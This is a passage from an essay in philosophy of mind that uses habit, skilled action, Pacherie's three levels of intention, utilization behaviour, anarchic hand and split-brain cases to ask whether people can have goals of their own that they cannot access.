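The driver's goal was to go to the shops, and she would have said so if a passenger had asked, but that goal wasn't guiding her when she took her usual turning for work. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* offers an explanation. Once a habit has formed, a familiar setting activates the response directly, and changing one's intentions does little to change the memory behind the habit. On this account, each landmark triggered the next turn and she needed no representation of the office to get there, so she was not being guided by a goal of going to work.

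Alternatively, getting into the car at eight in the morning might have activated the goal of reaching the office, which then guided the whole journey. If the passenger had asked her where she was going, she would have said "the shops", and perhaps only then noticed that she was on the wrong road. The goal of reaching the office would have been guiding her, but the question would not have brought it to mind. She would have discovered it by looking out of the window, as the passenger might.

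A closed road could distinguish the two explanations. If she worked out an unfamiliar detour to the office, still without noticing her mistake, some representation of the office must have been guiding her. If she noticed her mistake at the barrier and remembered she was going to the shops, a chain of triggered turns would be the simpler explanation. Pacherie's point about the brakes suggests that she would notice, since obstacles tend to make people aware of what they are doing.

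Even if she did find a detour, it would be doubtful whether going to work was her own goal that morning. She wants to get to the office on working days, but this was not one of them. When she notices where she is, she turns round, annoyed with herself, without having to weigh shopping against working. The smoker who has sworn to quit, by contrast, still wants the cigarettes after he notices that he is walking to the shop.

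Pacherie also discusses people who forget why they are doing something. A man goes to the kitchen for a glass of water, and when he gets there he can't think why he came. He still knows that he wanted to go to the kitchen, so he has forgotten his overall goal but not the more immediate one. He may infer that he had a reason without knowing what it was.

This comes closer to a counterexample than anything else in this section. For a few seconds he can't recall the goal even when asked directly, and it seems natural to say that he still wants the water. But he may be thirsty without the goal of getting a drink affecting what he does. He is standing next to the tap and not using it. A plan to walk in the Alps next summer is also inactive today, but it would start to guide the planner when it was time to book a train. His goal fails to guide him when and where it should. While he was walking,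 though, he was pursuing the goal of getting to the kitchen, and he could have reported that goal throughout. Still, the case suggests that we shouldn't treat every brief lapse of memory as the loss of a goal.

### Attention and memory in skilled action

Unlike strict habits, skills are flexible. Action scripts, the chains of stored movements that Levy uses to explain sleepwalking, allow only the adjustments that a person has already learned. A good tennis player returns serves that differ in speed, spin and direction from any she has faced before. If experts could do this without access to their goals, skill would be a much better counterexample than habit.

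In 2001 the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked experienced and novice golfers to describe how one should putt in general, and then to describe a putt they had just made. The experienced golfers said more than the novices about putting in general but less about the particular putt. They remembered more when they used an oddly bent and weighted putter, which kept them from relying on their usual movements. In 2002 Beilock, Carr and two colleagues reported that experienced golfers putted less accurately when they had to attend to their swing than when they had to listen for a tone.

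These results suggest that experts pay little attention to the steps of a familiar movement, and that attending to them can make performance worse. The golfer's missing memories are of how she moved, but she knew where she wanted the ball to go. The results also help explain why Armstrong's driver remembers so little, since a person who pays little attention to a routine will store few details of it, whether or not she could have described her aim at the time.

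The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further, arguing that an expert engaged in what he called absorbed coping responds directly to what the situation calls for, without thinking about what to do or representing a goal to work towards. People do the same when they move to a comfortable distance from a painting. Dreyfus thought that reflection disrupts this, and he liked to cite the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who could make difficult throws when he had to act at once but often missed easy ones when he had time to think.

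If Dreyfus is right, an expert can act purposefully without having a goal in the sense used here, a represented outcome. This may not be a reason to widen the definition, because even a completely absorbed player can answer a question about the match. If her coach shouts "What are you trying to do?", she can tell him that she is trying to keep her opponent at the back of the court. She may play the next shot badly because she thought about the goal, but that doesn't mean she was unable to think about it.

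In 2016, the philosophers Wayne Christensen and John Sutton and the psychologist Doris McIlwain argued against views like Dreyfus's, saying that skilled performance usually combines thought with automatic control. As people improve, automatic processes take over more of the details of a movement, which frees attention for the wider situation and for what to do next. An experienced driver hardly thinks about the steering wheel, so she can think about whether the car ahead will change lanes. In difficult conditions, such as on an icy road, she gives more attention to the steering again.

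This seems more plausible than Dreyfus's account for most skills, because experts often have to adapt to an opponent, the weather or a plan that is going wrong. Beilock and Carr's results are compatible with it. A short putt in a quiet laboratory requires few decisions beyond where to aim, and the golfers did worse when they attended to their swing, the part that practice had made automatic.

### Pacherie's three levels of intention

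*The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) explains more exactly how an overall aim can be available when the control of the movement is not. It distinguishes three levels of intention, each of which controls the action in its own way.

A distal intention settles what a person will do, often well in advance and in general terms. It must fit her beliefs and other plans. It also continues to control the action after she starts, so she may change the plan if a step fails or give it up if it has a side effect she dislikes. A proximal intention applies the plan to the situation she sees. A motor intention sets the details of the movement, such as the path of the arm and the shape of the grip.

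| Intention | Example | Can the person become conscious of its content? |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | To get a drink | Yes |
| Proximal | To pick up this cup now | Usually, though she may not be attending to it |
| Motor | To close the fingers round the handle at a certain angle | At most in outline |

All three intentions normally operate together, and the more general ones set the task for the more specific ones. A person grips the same cup one way to drink from it and another way to turn it upside down. But a routine action can start with a motor intention alone. If the person then notices what she is doing and decides to carry on, a proximal intention begins to control the action as well.

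People are unaware of the lowest level partly because conscious perception is too slow for the fastest corrections. Pacherie describes experiments in which people pointed at a target that sometimes moved by several degrees after they had started. They reached the target without noticing that it had moved or that they had corrected their movements.

Motor intentions are a serious challenge to the weak claim. Pacherie argues that they count as intentions because they represent goals and the means to them, cause the movements they represent, and succeed when the world comes to match them. The pointing hand changed course to reach its target, as goal-directed behaviour should. In her 2007 paper, she doubts whether the contents controlling such rapid corrections could become conscious even in principle.

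It is much less clear that a particular angle of the fingers is a goal of the person's own. According to Pacherie, distal intentions can be consistent with a person's beliefs and desires because all of them are made of concepts. The motor system has only limited access to the rest of what the person knows. When a visual illusion misleads her about an object, the first commands to her hand may be largely unaffected. It would be circular to deny her ownership merely because the content is unavailable, but we can also look at what would make the grip change. If she decides to turn a cup over instead of drinking from it, she will grip it differently. What she wants affects her grip only through the aim of drinking from the cup or turning it over, and that aim is both her own and accessible.

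In another experiment, people's movements continued against their current aim. Yves Rossetti and colleagues asked people to point at a green target, and to follow it if it jumped but stop if it changed colour. On some trials it did both at once. Within a window of roughly 200 to 290 milliseconds, people's hands followed the target to its new position instead of stopping. Pacherie concludes that motor intentions are not entirely under the control of proximal intentions. The participants' movements still served an aim they had been told to abandon. They could have said what that aim was, since it had been their own until the colour changed.

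## Whose goals do utilization behaviour and the anarchic hand serve?

Some people with brain damage pick up and use whatever is within reach, although they had no reason to a moment earlier. People with utilization behaviour see nothing odd in this. In people with an anarchic hand, one hand does this against their will, and many try to stop it. Unlike the sleepwalker Kenneth Parks, these patients are awake, so doctors can ask them what they are trying to do.

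### Utilization behaviour

The French neurologist Lhermitte (1983), in *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes*, described five patients who used objects without being asked. He made sure the patient's hands were free, showed her an everyday object such as a glass, and brought it within reach of one hand. Most healthy people would ask what they were supposed to do with it, as Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014) note in *Utilization Behavior*. Lhermitte's patients took the object and used it. One man put on a pair of glasses that Lhermitte had placed in front of him. When Lhermitte put down a second pair and then a third, the man put those on too, wearing all three at once.

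The patients were not surprised by what they had done. When Lhermitte asked why they had used the objects, they gave answers such as "I thought you wanted me to use them". He concluded that they took the sight of an object as an order to use it. In his view, the parietal lobes draw people towards the things they see and touch, the frontal lobes normally restrain this tendency, and frontal damage releases it.

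He later observed two patients in more natural settings, including a lecture room, a car and a garden, and described them in *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986). When he told one of them that the flat they were visiting was a museum, the man began commenting on the pictures as if they were on display. Some pictures were standing on the floor, and when the man noticed a hammer and nails, he hammered a nail into the wall and hung one.

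Lhermitte had given these patients some reason to think that he wanted them to do something, since a doctor who silently moves a glass towards someone's hand seems to be inviting her to drink. In *The origins of utilization behaviour*, Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989) therefore tested whether a patient would use objects without such an invitation. The patient, who had damage low on the inner side of both frontal lobes, was supposed to be doing other tasks but picked up and used irrelevant objects that nobody had drawn attention to. This happened most often in the short breaks between tasks, and more often when the task involved listening and speaking than when it involved looking and moving. They called this behaviour "incidental", and used "induced" for utilization behaviour that appears only with Lhermitte's procedure.

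How common either form is depends heavily on the patients and the method. Lhermitte and two colleagues reported in 1986 that 96% of 29 patients with damage confined to the frontal lobes either used objects in this way or imitated the examiner. But Iaccarino and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Besnard and others followed Lhermitte's procedure with 30 patients with frontal damage. Only 3 used objects, and none showed the incidental form. Another team saw the incidental form in 66% of people with one type of frontotemporal dementia.

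Besnard and colleagues suggested that these patients misjudge what the examiner intends. If so, the man with the glasses had an ordinary goal, to do what the doctor wanted, and he stated it when Lhermitte asked. He was wrong only about what the doctor wanted. This account is plausible for the induced form, but harder to apply to Shallice and colleagues' patient, who knew that the examiners wanted something else.

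### How objects trigger routines

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) had already proposed a theory that could explain such behaviour. On their theory, the brain stores each well-learned action as a schema, a kind of program for carrying it out. A schema's activation depends on how well the situation matches its trigger conditions, on the person's motivation, and on other schemas, which may support it or compete with it. When its activation passes a threshold, the schema takes control of the movement.

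Two schemas conflict if, for example, both need the same hand. Norman and Shallice called the process that resolves such conflicts contention scheduling. Competing schemas inhibit one another until one is selected, which is enough for routine actions. A separate supervisory attentional system operates when an action is new, difficult or dangerous, or when a person has to plan or resist a habit. It controls the body indirectly, by increasing the activation of some schemas and reducing that of others. Norman and Shallice identified the will with this use of attention to control action.

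We can illustrate the theory with made-up numbers. Suppose a schema needs an activation of 10 to take control, and a glass within reach gives the schema for drinking an activation of 12. In a healthy person who is talking to her doctor, the supervisory system lowers this to 7, so she leaves the glass alone. In a patient whose supervisory system no longer works, the activation stays at 12 and she drinks. If she is copying a drawing, the schema for drawing also needs her hand and may lower the activation of the drinking schema by 4, to 8. Once she finishes the drawing, the activation goes back to 12. Answering questions does not need her hand, so it would inhibit drinking much less than drawing does.

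The theory can therefore explain why Shallice and colleagues' patient used objects most often between tasks, and more often during tasks that left the hands free. It doesn't settle whether the patient had a goal. According to *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment*, which summarises the theory, a selected schema keeps running until something switches it off, a more active schema blocks it, or it satisfies its goal. But a schema could have a "goal" in this sense merely because it stops at a certain point, as a washing machine does at the end of its cycle. The definition used here requires a represented outcome that guides the behaviour.

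### Do these patients have goals of their own?

The man with three pairs of glasses may have had no goal. People usually wear glasses to see better, and a second pair on top of the first doesn't help. If he had been guided by that outcome, he should have stopped after one pair, just as a rat that is working for food stops pressing the lever when it no longer wants the food. (If he was trying to please Lhermitte, of course, he had a reason to put on all three.)

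The man who hung the painting is harder to explain in this way. The sight of a hammer might trigger hammering, but he used the hammer, a nail and a painting together to produce a sensible result. Hearing that he was in a museum also seems to have influenced him. This suggests that he represented the outcome of having the picture on the wall.

It is less clear whether that goal was his own. According to a theory by the neuroscientist Chris Frith and colleagues, which Iaccarino and colleagues summarise, such patients can no longer represent personal goals. They therefore have nothing to compare their actions with, and can't recognise and hold back an inappropriate action. This fits the apathy of Lhermitte's patients when nothing around them prompted them to act. It also fits the philosopher Joana Rigato's report, in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It* (2019), that patients who recovered were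 puzzled by their earlier behaviour and by "the fact that they had no controlling thoughts of their own".

Rigato concludes that the patients' intentions are not their own because brain damage implants them. She compares these intentions to a virus that uses a cell's machinery to copy itself. But where a goal comes from can't determine whose it is. The smell of bread may give a man walking past a bakery the goal of buying some, and that goal is still his. He will walk on, though, if he remembers that he has no money or is late for a train. By contrast, some patients with utilization behaviour go on using an object after the examiner has told them not to, and admit that he told them. Their other beliefs and aims seem to have little effect on what they are doing, which is a better reason to doubt that the goal is theirs.

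Either way, utilization behaviour is not a counterexample to the weak claim that a goal must be accessible to be a person's own. The man in the flat could presumably have said that he was hanging a picture. If that was his own goal, it was accessible to him. If it wasn't, his case shows at most that people can report a goal that isn't theirs. Even that conclusion assumes that being able to report a goal is enough to make it globally available. Block's definition also requires that a person can reason with a content and use it to control action rationally, which these patients seem much less able to do.

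Their explanations may also come too late to be evidence of access. On Frith's theory, a patient becomes aware of an action only after performing it, and might then work out a purpose for it. To test this, an examiner could ask "What are you about to do?" while the patient was still reaching for the hammer.

### The anarchic hand

According to *Alien hand phenomena: a review with the addition of six personal cases* (2000), the term "alien hand" originally described a patient who could not recognise her own hand by touch, for example when she felt it behind her back. Doctors later used the term for several other conditions, including unwilled movements. The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala and his colleagues proposed the name "anarchic hand" for a hand that carries out complex, unwanted actions but that the patient still recognises as part of her body.

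*Anarchic hand with abnormal agency following right inferior parietal lobe damage* (Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues) describes LX, a 26-year-old woman who had multiple sclerosis and then a stroke in her right parietal lobe. Her left hand sometimes took food out of her supermarket trolley. It also closed doors, picked up pens, and at night pulled her hair or "strangled" her. She said it would grab things and keep holding them "without meaning to do this", and that its sudden movements scared her. The arm felt strange to her, and she sometimes called it "it", but she never said it wasn't hers.

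Patients often try to restrain the hand by sitting on it, putting it in a pocket or holding it with the other hand. Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024), in *Anarchy in the brain*, describe a 47-year-old woman, VR, whose left hand went into the pocket of a doctor's white coat during an examination. It also grasped objects, which she had to prise out with her right hand. She spoke of the hand as if it were another person. Another patient complained that his left hand touched people and did not do what he wanted.

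Researchers usually distinguish three forms of the disorder by where the damage is. The frontal form often involves the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of each frontal lobe that helps people start movements and hold them back. The callosal form involves the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's hemispheres.

| Form | Usual damage | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
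| Frontal | Supplementary motor area and nearby regions, often with the front of the corpus callosum | The hand gropes for objects, grasps them and uses them |
| Callosal | Corpus callosum, sometimes with frontal damage | The hand interferes with what the other hand is doing |
| Posterior | Parietal lobe, more often the right one | The hand makes unwilled movements, and the arm may feel strange or numb |

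These forms overlap. In *Right-sided anarchic (alien) hand*, Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler (1991) described a patient with an anarchic right hand who had damage to both frontal lobes and the corpus callosum. They proposed that the condition is short-lived when only the corpus callosum is damaged, and lasts only if the inner part of the frontal lobe is damaged too. Their 1994 chapter, *The anarchic hand*, is accordingly subtitled "a frontomesial sign".

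LX's case does not fit that description well, and she is not a rare exception. Jenkinson and colleagues cite a search of one neurology department's records that found 14 people who developed such movements after a stroke. All 14 had parietal damage, but the search also included people whose limb felt foreign to them, so it may have favoured the posterior form. Pacella and colleagues found no grey-matter area damaged in all three of their patients. All three did have damage to the connections between regions, including the corpus callosum and long pathways within one hemisphere. The disorder may therefore depend less on losing a particular region than on disconnecting the regions that control the hand from other regions.

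A 2007 brain-imaging study by Assal, Schwartz and Vuilleumier, which Jenkinson and colleagues summarise, supports this idea. The patient had extensive damage to his right parietal lobe, and the fingers of his left hand sometimes bent and straightened without his willing it. During these movements, the researchers saw activity only in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. When he moved the same hand deliberately, parietal and premotor areas on both sides of the brain were also active.

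This looks like the difference between local processing and broadcast that global workspace theory describes. But the study involved one patient, and bending and straightening the fingers has no obvious purpose. We can't tell from this study whether there would be as little brain activity when an anarchic hand takes a tin out of a shopping trolley, a movement that might have a goal.

### Why does only one group disown its actions?

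People with utilization behaviour and people with an anarchic hand both act on nearby objects when they have no good reason to. In *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior* (2007), Pacherie asks why the first group accept these actions as their own while the second disown them. She tests two theories of the sense of agency.

The first theory explains the sense of agency by how the brain controls movement. When a woman reaches for a cup, her motor system works out the commands that will bring her hand to it. It also uses a copy of those commands to predict what she will feel and see as her arm moves. Mechanisms called comparators then check the prediction against what she wanted and against what happens. If the prediction matches both, she feels that she is moving her arm. If it doesn't, the motor system can correct the movement, and she may feel that something else caused it.

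There is good evidence that the brain makes such predictions. People find it hard to tickle themselves, because a touch they have predicted feels weaker. Patients with schizophrenia who believe an outside force controls their movements show less of this weakening, and can tickle themselves. In other experiments, people pressed a button that produced a tone, and judged the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they were. This effect disappeared when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger press the button.

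Pacherie argues that comparators can't explain the difference between the two groups. Both groups handle objects skilfully and successfully, so their comparators seem to be working. Neither group claims, as some patients with schizophrenia do, that the CIA or a computer is moving them. If the sense of agency came only from comparators, both groups should feel that they are performing the actions.

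The other theory is that people work out what they are doing by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. On this view, a mechanism that Pacherie calls the narrator selects the story that best fits what a person takes her beliefs and desires to be. Young children who achieve something by luck, for example, often say they meant to do it. People who have followed a hypnotist's suggestion may invent elaborate reasons for their behaviour.

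This theory doesn't easily explain the difference either. A long-standing tendency to disown one's actions wouldn't explain it, since we would expect to find that tendency equally often in both groups. A damaged narrator probably isn't the cause of an anarchic hand, since the patient makes sense of everything else she does. The narrator is more plausibly damaged in utilization behaviour, because people who invent explanations usually give personal reasons, whereas these patients say only things like "I thought this was the thing to do".

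We could then combine the two theories. The comparators would give both groups a basic feeling of agency, which the narrator would then accept or reject. A woman with an anarchic hand would reject this feeling because taking food out of her trolley makes no sense to her. A man with utilization behaviour would accept it because his narrator no longer checks whether his actions make sense.

Pacherie thinks this is still not enough, for three reasons:

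- People with utilization behaviour have lost more than the ability to judge their actions. They also seem unable to form intentions without a prompt from outside, which people with an anarchic hand can still do.
- Noticing that an action doesn't fit one's intentions is not enough to make one disown it. The driver who sets off for the shops and finds herself at the office is annoyed, but she doesn't say that somebody else drove. She can simply turn round, whereas people with an anarchic hand try to stop it and fail.
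- An anarchic hand sometimes does what the patient would have wanted. One man complained that his right hand performed movements before he had intended them. These movements fitted his plans, so his narrator had no reason to reject them, but they still felt wrong to him.

Pacherie therefore adds a third mechanism, between the comparators and the narrator. It belongs to the system that forms a person's intentions and carries them out. When this system produces an action, the person feels an urge or effort that is missing when an object triggers the same movement. She also suggests that signals from this system link the intention to the movement in the person's experience.

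People with utilization behaviour have lost this system, so they can't notice that an action lacks the feeling of being willed. In people with an anarchic hand, the system still forms intentions but can't impose them on that hand, so they correctly feel that their will is powerless over it.

Some of the evidence for the third mechanism comes from the supplementary motor area. Electrical stimulation there can give people an urge to move even when they don't move. In another experiment, people pressed a key when they heard a sound and reported when they had pressed it. A magnetic pulse over the primary motor cortex delayed the movement a lot, but delayed people's awareness of it much less. A pulse over the supplementary motor area delayed the movement much less and the awareness more. These results suggest that this area contributes to the experience of acting, but they don't show that it links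 intentions to movements, and Pacherie presents that part of her account as speculation.

Her account also fits the neurologist Gary Goldberg's theory that damage to the inner frontal system on one side of the brain causes an anarchic hand, while more extensive damage on both sides causes utilization behaviour. Iaccarino and colleagues mention a patient who developed utilization behaviour after a stroke in both supplementary motor areas. The researchers who studied the case called it a "double anarchic hand". But Lhermitte also saw utilization behaviour in people with damage to only one frontal lobe, so the number of damaged sides can't be the whole explanation.

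LX's case raises another difficulty for Pacherie, who assumes that people with an anarchic hand have working comparators. That may be true of the frontal form, but LX's damage was in the parietal lobe, which helps to predict and monitor movements, and she could not feel the position of her fingers, wrist or elbow. Jenkinson and colleagues concluded that her awareness of her movements was disturbed more generally. People may therefore disown a hand's actions for different reasons.

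### Does the patient know what the hand is trying to do?

An anarchic hand would refute the weak claim only if the patient had a goal of her own that she couldn't access. Pacella and colleagues think the patient's awareness of her intention to move is impaired, so that when the movement begins she doesn't realise she is its source. If they are right and the intention is hers, she might have a goal without knowing it.

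The anarchic hand must have at least a motor intention, the kind that sets the details of a movement, because it reaches objects and closes around them accurately. It is harder to say whether a further goal guides it, and much of what anarchic hands do can be explained without one. A touch on the palm may be enough to make the hand close, and one of Pacella and colleagues' patients had an arm that floated upwards for no apparent reason. Unbuttoning a shirt looks more purposeful, but a person has done that thousands of times and may have a schema for it. We would have better evidence of a goal if the hand got past an unfamiliar obstacle, for example by opening a new kind of box to get at a pen inside.

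If there is a goal, the patient seems to learn about it the same way onlookers do. Rigato says that patients don't know what the hand is doing unless they see it. That may have been true of LX, but not of everyone with the disorder, since VR had normal sensation in her hand and could presumably feel it moving towards the doctor's pocket. Feeling it move wouldn't by itself have told her why it was going there. The doctor could also see where it was going, and VR may have been as surprised as he was.

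An experimenter could test this by stopping the hand halfway and asking the patient which of several objects it was about to take. An observer would watch the same movement and also guess. If the patient did no better than the observer, she would have no special knowledge of the movement's aim. If she did much better even without feeling or seeing the movement, that would suggest that the aim was accessible to her.

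### Whose goal is it?

Even if the hand has a goal that the patient can't access, her case is a counterexample only if the goal is hers. She says it isn't, but people can disown goals that are theirs, so we need evidence about how the goal fits with the rest of what she wants.

A person's grip on a cup serves a goal of her own because it depends on what she wants to do with the cup. The movements of LX's hand do not seem to have depended on her aims in this way. The hand was taking food out of the trolley while she was putting it in, and it didn't stop when she wanted it to.

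The case of a patient known as MA is more striking. When an examiner asked him to grasp the examiner's fingers with his anarchic left hand, he did so, but could not let go however hard he tried. As soon as the examiner ordered him to let go, he did. Pacherie mentions this case to show that other people's words, as well as objects, can trigger what an anarchic hand does. It also shows that the hand was not simply stuck, because the examiner's order released the grip even though MA's own wish to let go had not.

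The experiments and clinical observations that Pacherie cites suggest that nearby objects influence an anarchic hand unusually easily. This is evidence against the view that the hand expresses wishes the patient won't admit to, such as VR's possible curiosity about what the doctor kept in his pocket. If hidden wishes explained the hand's behaviour, it should depend on the patient's particular desires. A hungry patient's hand should reach for food more than for other objects, and should do so less once she has eaten, as in a devaluation test.

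The man whose hand moved before he intended it to is the best candidate for an exception. His hand did things he was about to want to do, so the goals may have been his own before he knew about them. But an object could also have triggered both the movement and, a moment later, the intention. If he saw a cup of coffee, his hand might have gone towards it at once, while he took slightly longer to decide to drink. Even if the first explanation is right, we would need to know whether he could have named the goal if asked just before the hand moved.

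In most cases of anarchic hand, then, we have little reason to think the goal is the patient's own. A goal that isn't hers can't refute the weak claim, whether or not she can access it.

Such a case doesn't do much to support the claim either. The hand's goal is cut off from the global workspace, but also from the patient's control and her values, and any of these could be why the goal isn't hers. To separate the lack of access from the other two, we would need a patient who could not access the hand's goal but whose hand still changed what it was doing when she learned something relevant or changed her mind about what mattered. If her hand stopped taking food out of the trolley when she learned that the food was for her children, we would have more reason to count the goal as hers.

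### Can the sense of agency show whose goal it is?

Patients' feelings about what they did are a poor guide to whose goals they were pursuing. Someone with utilization behaviour accepts an action that may serve no goal of his own, and is puzzled by it if he recovers. Conversely, a patient can feel little control over an action she meant to perform. Jenkinson and colleagues asked LX and eight healthy people to raise and lower the left index finger for 90 seconds while watching the hand on a screen, and then to rate how far they had felt in control, from −3 to +3. When the screen showed what their finger was really doing, the healthy people reported a strong sense of agency. LX's rating was much lower, although she had moved the finger on purpose.

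When the screen showed an old recording that didn't match what people were doing, the healthy participants rated their agency low, and LX rated hers higher than they did. Across all the conditions, her ratings stayed between −0.5 and +1. She couldn't feel where her arm was, which may explain some of this, and we can't tell from one patient how common the problem is. But moving the finger was her own goal in the ordinary sense that she had agreed to do it and was doing it, and her weak feeling of agency gives us no reason to deny that.

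A patient's complaints are still useful evidence about her intentions. When VR prises an object out of her left hand, she shows that she can form an intention and that the hand isn't following it. But if a patient with utilization behaviour doesn't complain, that isn't evidence that his actions agree with his intentions, because he may not have formed any.

Suppose a man with an anarchic left hand has a second stroke, on the other side of his brain. He now uses any object he sees, with either hand, and no longer complains about the left one. If we relied on his sense of agency, we would have to say that the second stroke had made the left hand's goals his own. It seems much more likely that he has lost the intentions that used to conflict with them.

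## Does a split-brain patient have one set of goals or two?

A patient with an anarchic hand loses control of one hand but otherwise plans and talks much as before. Surgery for severe epilepsy sometimes divides the brain more evenly. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 million or more nerve fibres, to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. If a patient then had a goal in one hemisphere that the other could not use, that goal might be his own without being globally available.

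The first studies of split-brain patients, in the 1940s, found very little wrong. According to Thomasy's *Split Brain Syndrome*, the patients did about as well on tests of vision and language as before the operation, and had no trouble with everyday life. But the neurobiologist Roger Sperry later found that in cats and monkeys the separated hemispheres could perceive, learn and remember independently. In the 1960s he and his graduate student Michael Gazzaniga tested whether the same was true of people.

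### How to show a word to one hemisphere

Split-brain experiments depend on how the nerves cross. Each hemisphere receives what a person sees on the opposite side of the point she is looking at, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere controls speech. Normally the corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres, so this division makes no difference. In a split-brain patient, an experimenter can send a word to only one hemisphere by flashing it to one side of that point, too briefly for the eyes to move towards it.

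The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) describes a trial with the word "TAXABLE". The patient looks at the middle of a screen while "TAX" appears on the left and "ABLE" on the right. If the experimenter asks him to say what he saw, he says "ABLE", because only those letters reached the hemisphere that controls speech. If she asks him to write it with his left hand, he usually writes "TAX".

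Touch works in a similar way. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the psychologist Michael Miller describes putting a comb in the left hand of a patient whose eyes are closed. The patient can't say what it is, but when told to use the object, he combs his hair.

Combing one's hair is a purposeful action, but this case doesn't show that the patient has a goal he can't report, because he heard the request and could say that he was trying to do what the experimenter had asked. Like the nurse with the swapped syringe, he knows his goal but is missing a fact about his action. Most split-brain experiments have the same limitation, because they give the two hemispheres different information but the same task.

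### Two answers about a job

To find two sets of goals, we need evidence that the hemispheres differ in what they lead the patient to want. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga reported such evidence in *A divided mind* (1977). They studied a teenage boy known as P.S., whose right hemisphere could not produce speech but understood language unusually well. He could spell words with his left hand, using letter tiles. The experimenters asked him questions aloud but left out the key word, which they flashed in his left visual field so that only his right hemisphere received the whole question. When they asked in this way what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race", although when he answered aloud he said he wanted to be a draughtsman.

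In the same study, he rated how much he liked various people, objects and ideas on a scale from one to seven. According to Thomasy, he sometimes chose different numbers with his two hands.

The two job answers don't by themselves show that P.S. had two sets of goals, since many teenagers with only one set would say "racing driver" on Monday and "draughtsman" on Tuesday. We would need to know whether P.S. kept giving the same two answers over several weeks. Liking the sound of a job is also not enough to make it a goal in the sense used here, because it may not guide anything he does. If P.S. had saved up for drawing lessons, and had kept turning the pages of a magazine to the racing cars with his left hand, there would be better evidence that he had two goals in different hemispheres.

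### Hands that work against each other

Conflicting actions would be more convincing evidence of two sets of goals than conflicting answers. One early patient sometimes pulled his trousers up with one hand and down with the other. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* gives a similar example of a patient who knows what to wear but reaches for something else with one hand. This is the callosal form of anarchic hand, and it raises the same doubts about whether the hand has a goal and whose goal it is. The review adds that patients treat such a hand as an annoyance and don't report that another personality has taken over.

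These conflicts usually don't last. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about what the operation does to consciousness, places them in the early period after surgery and calls the reports anecdotal. *The splenium of the corpus callosum* describes the effects of disconnection, including an alien limb, as often transient. How quickly they fade probably varies a good deal. *Heterogeneity of trans-callosal structural connectivity and effects on resting state subnetwork integrity* notes that it is unclear why several of these syndromes improve.

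A split-brain patient's hands might stop interfering with each other because both hemispheres now have the same goal, or because one hemisphere usually controls the action. Only the first would mean that the patient no longer had two competing goals.

### Reasons and goals that patients make up

In a later experiment with P.S., Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed him a chicken's claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left. They asked him to choose the pictures that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

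The shovel actually went with the snow, but the hemisphere that controlled P.S.'s speech had no information about the snow. He had seen himself choose a shovel and thought of a reason that made sense. He apparently did not think he was lying or guessing. Gazzaniga called the process that produces such explanations the "interpreter".

Patients don't always give a reason. De Haan and colleagues describe a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. He had no idea why he had drawn it.

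*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent example. A patient called TJ tried to copy patterns by arranging coloured cubes with her right hand. She couldn't even form a two-by-two square, and after a while she said that something was wrong with her vision. When she switched to her left hand, she quickly made most of the patterns, so her eyesight was evidently good enough. The right hemisphere, which is better at this kind of task in most people, could no longer guide her right hand.

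In each of these cases, though, the patient was wrong about a reason or a cause, not about the goal. P.S. was trying to choose matching pictures and TJ was trying to copy a pattern, and both could have reported those goals.

Gazzaniga also described a case in which the goal itself seems to have been made up. When experimenters flashed the word "walk" on a patient's left, he stood up and began to leave. They asked where he was going, and he said he was going to get a Coke. If the word had given him the goal of walking, as the experimenters intended, he named a different goal when they asked him directly. (If he then went and got a Coke, the goal he had made up would have become a real one.)

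This case is the best candidate so far for a goal that a person has and cannot report. But the word might have triggered only the movements of standing up and walking, without any representation of an outcome. To rule this out, an experimenter could put a table between the patient and a window, tell him to go to whatever place was named on the screen, and then flash "window". If he walked round the table to the window and still said he was going for a Coke, it would be hard to deny that some representation of the window was guiding him.

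### Pinto's challenge to the textbook account

If each hemisphere has its own conscious agent, a patient should be able to respond to things on his left only with his left hand, and to things on his right only aloud or with his right hand. According to OUPblog, earlier researchers had described this pattern without measuring how strong it was. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, measured it in two patients whose scans confirmed that the whole corpus callosum was gone.

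Pinto and colleagues did not find this pattern. The patients could tell that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. They also did well above chance at recognising where it was, how it was oriented and what it was. This held even for only the answers they felt confident about. But they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that a split-brain patient is one conscious agent whose perception is divided. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film in which the sound and the picture are out of step.

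Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) thought that cross-cueing could explain the results without a single agent. In cross-cueing, one hemisphere causes a small movement, such as a glance or a facial twitch, and the other gets information from it. Joe once did something like this openly. After a digit appeared on his left, he guessed aloud what it was and pointed up or down with his left hand to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he got the right answer. If there are only four possible pictures, two yes-or-no signals can identify the right one, so cues too small for an experimenter to notice might be enough.

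There are other possible explanations. Each hemisphere has some control over the upper arm on its own side, and the surgery leaves many connections below the cortex intact. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* discusses a patient in whom some brain networks still spanned both hemispheres about four decades after a complete cut, probably through such connections. Discover points out that Pinto's patients had also had surgery decades earlier, which gave their brains a long time to adapt.

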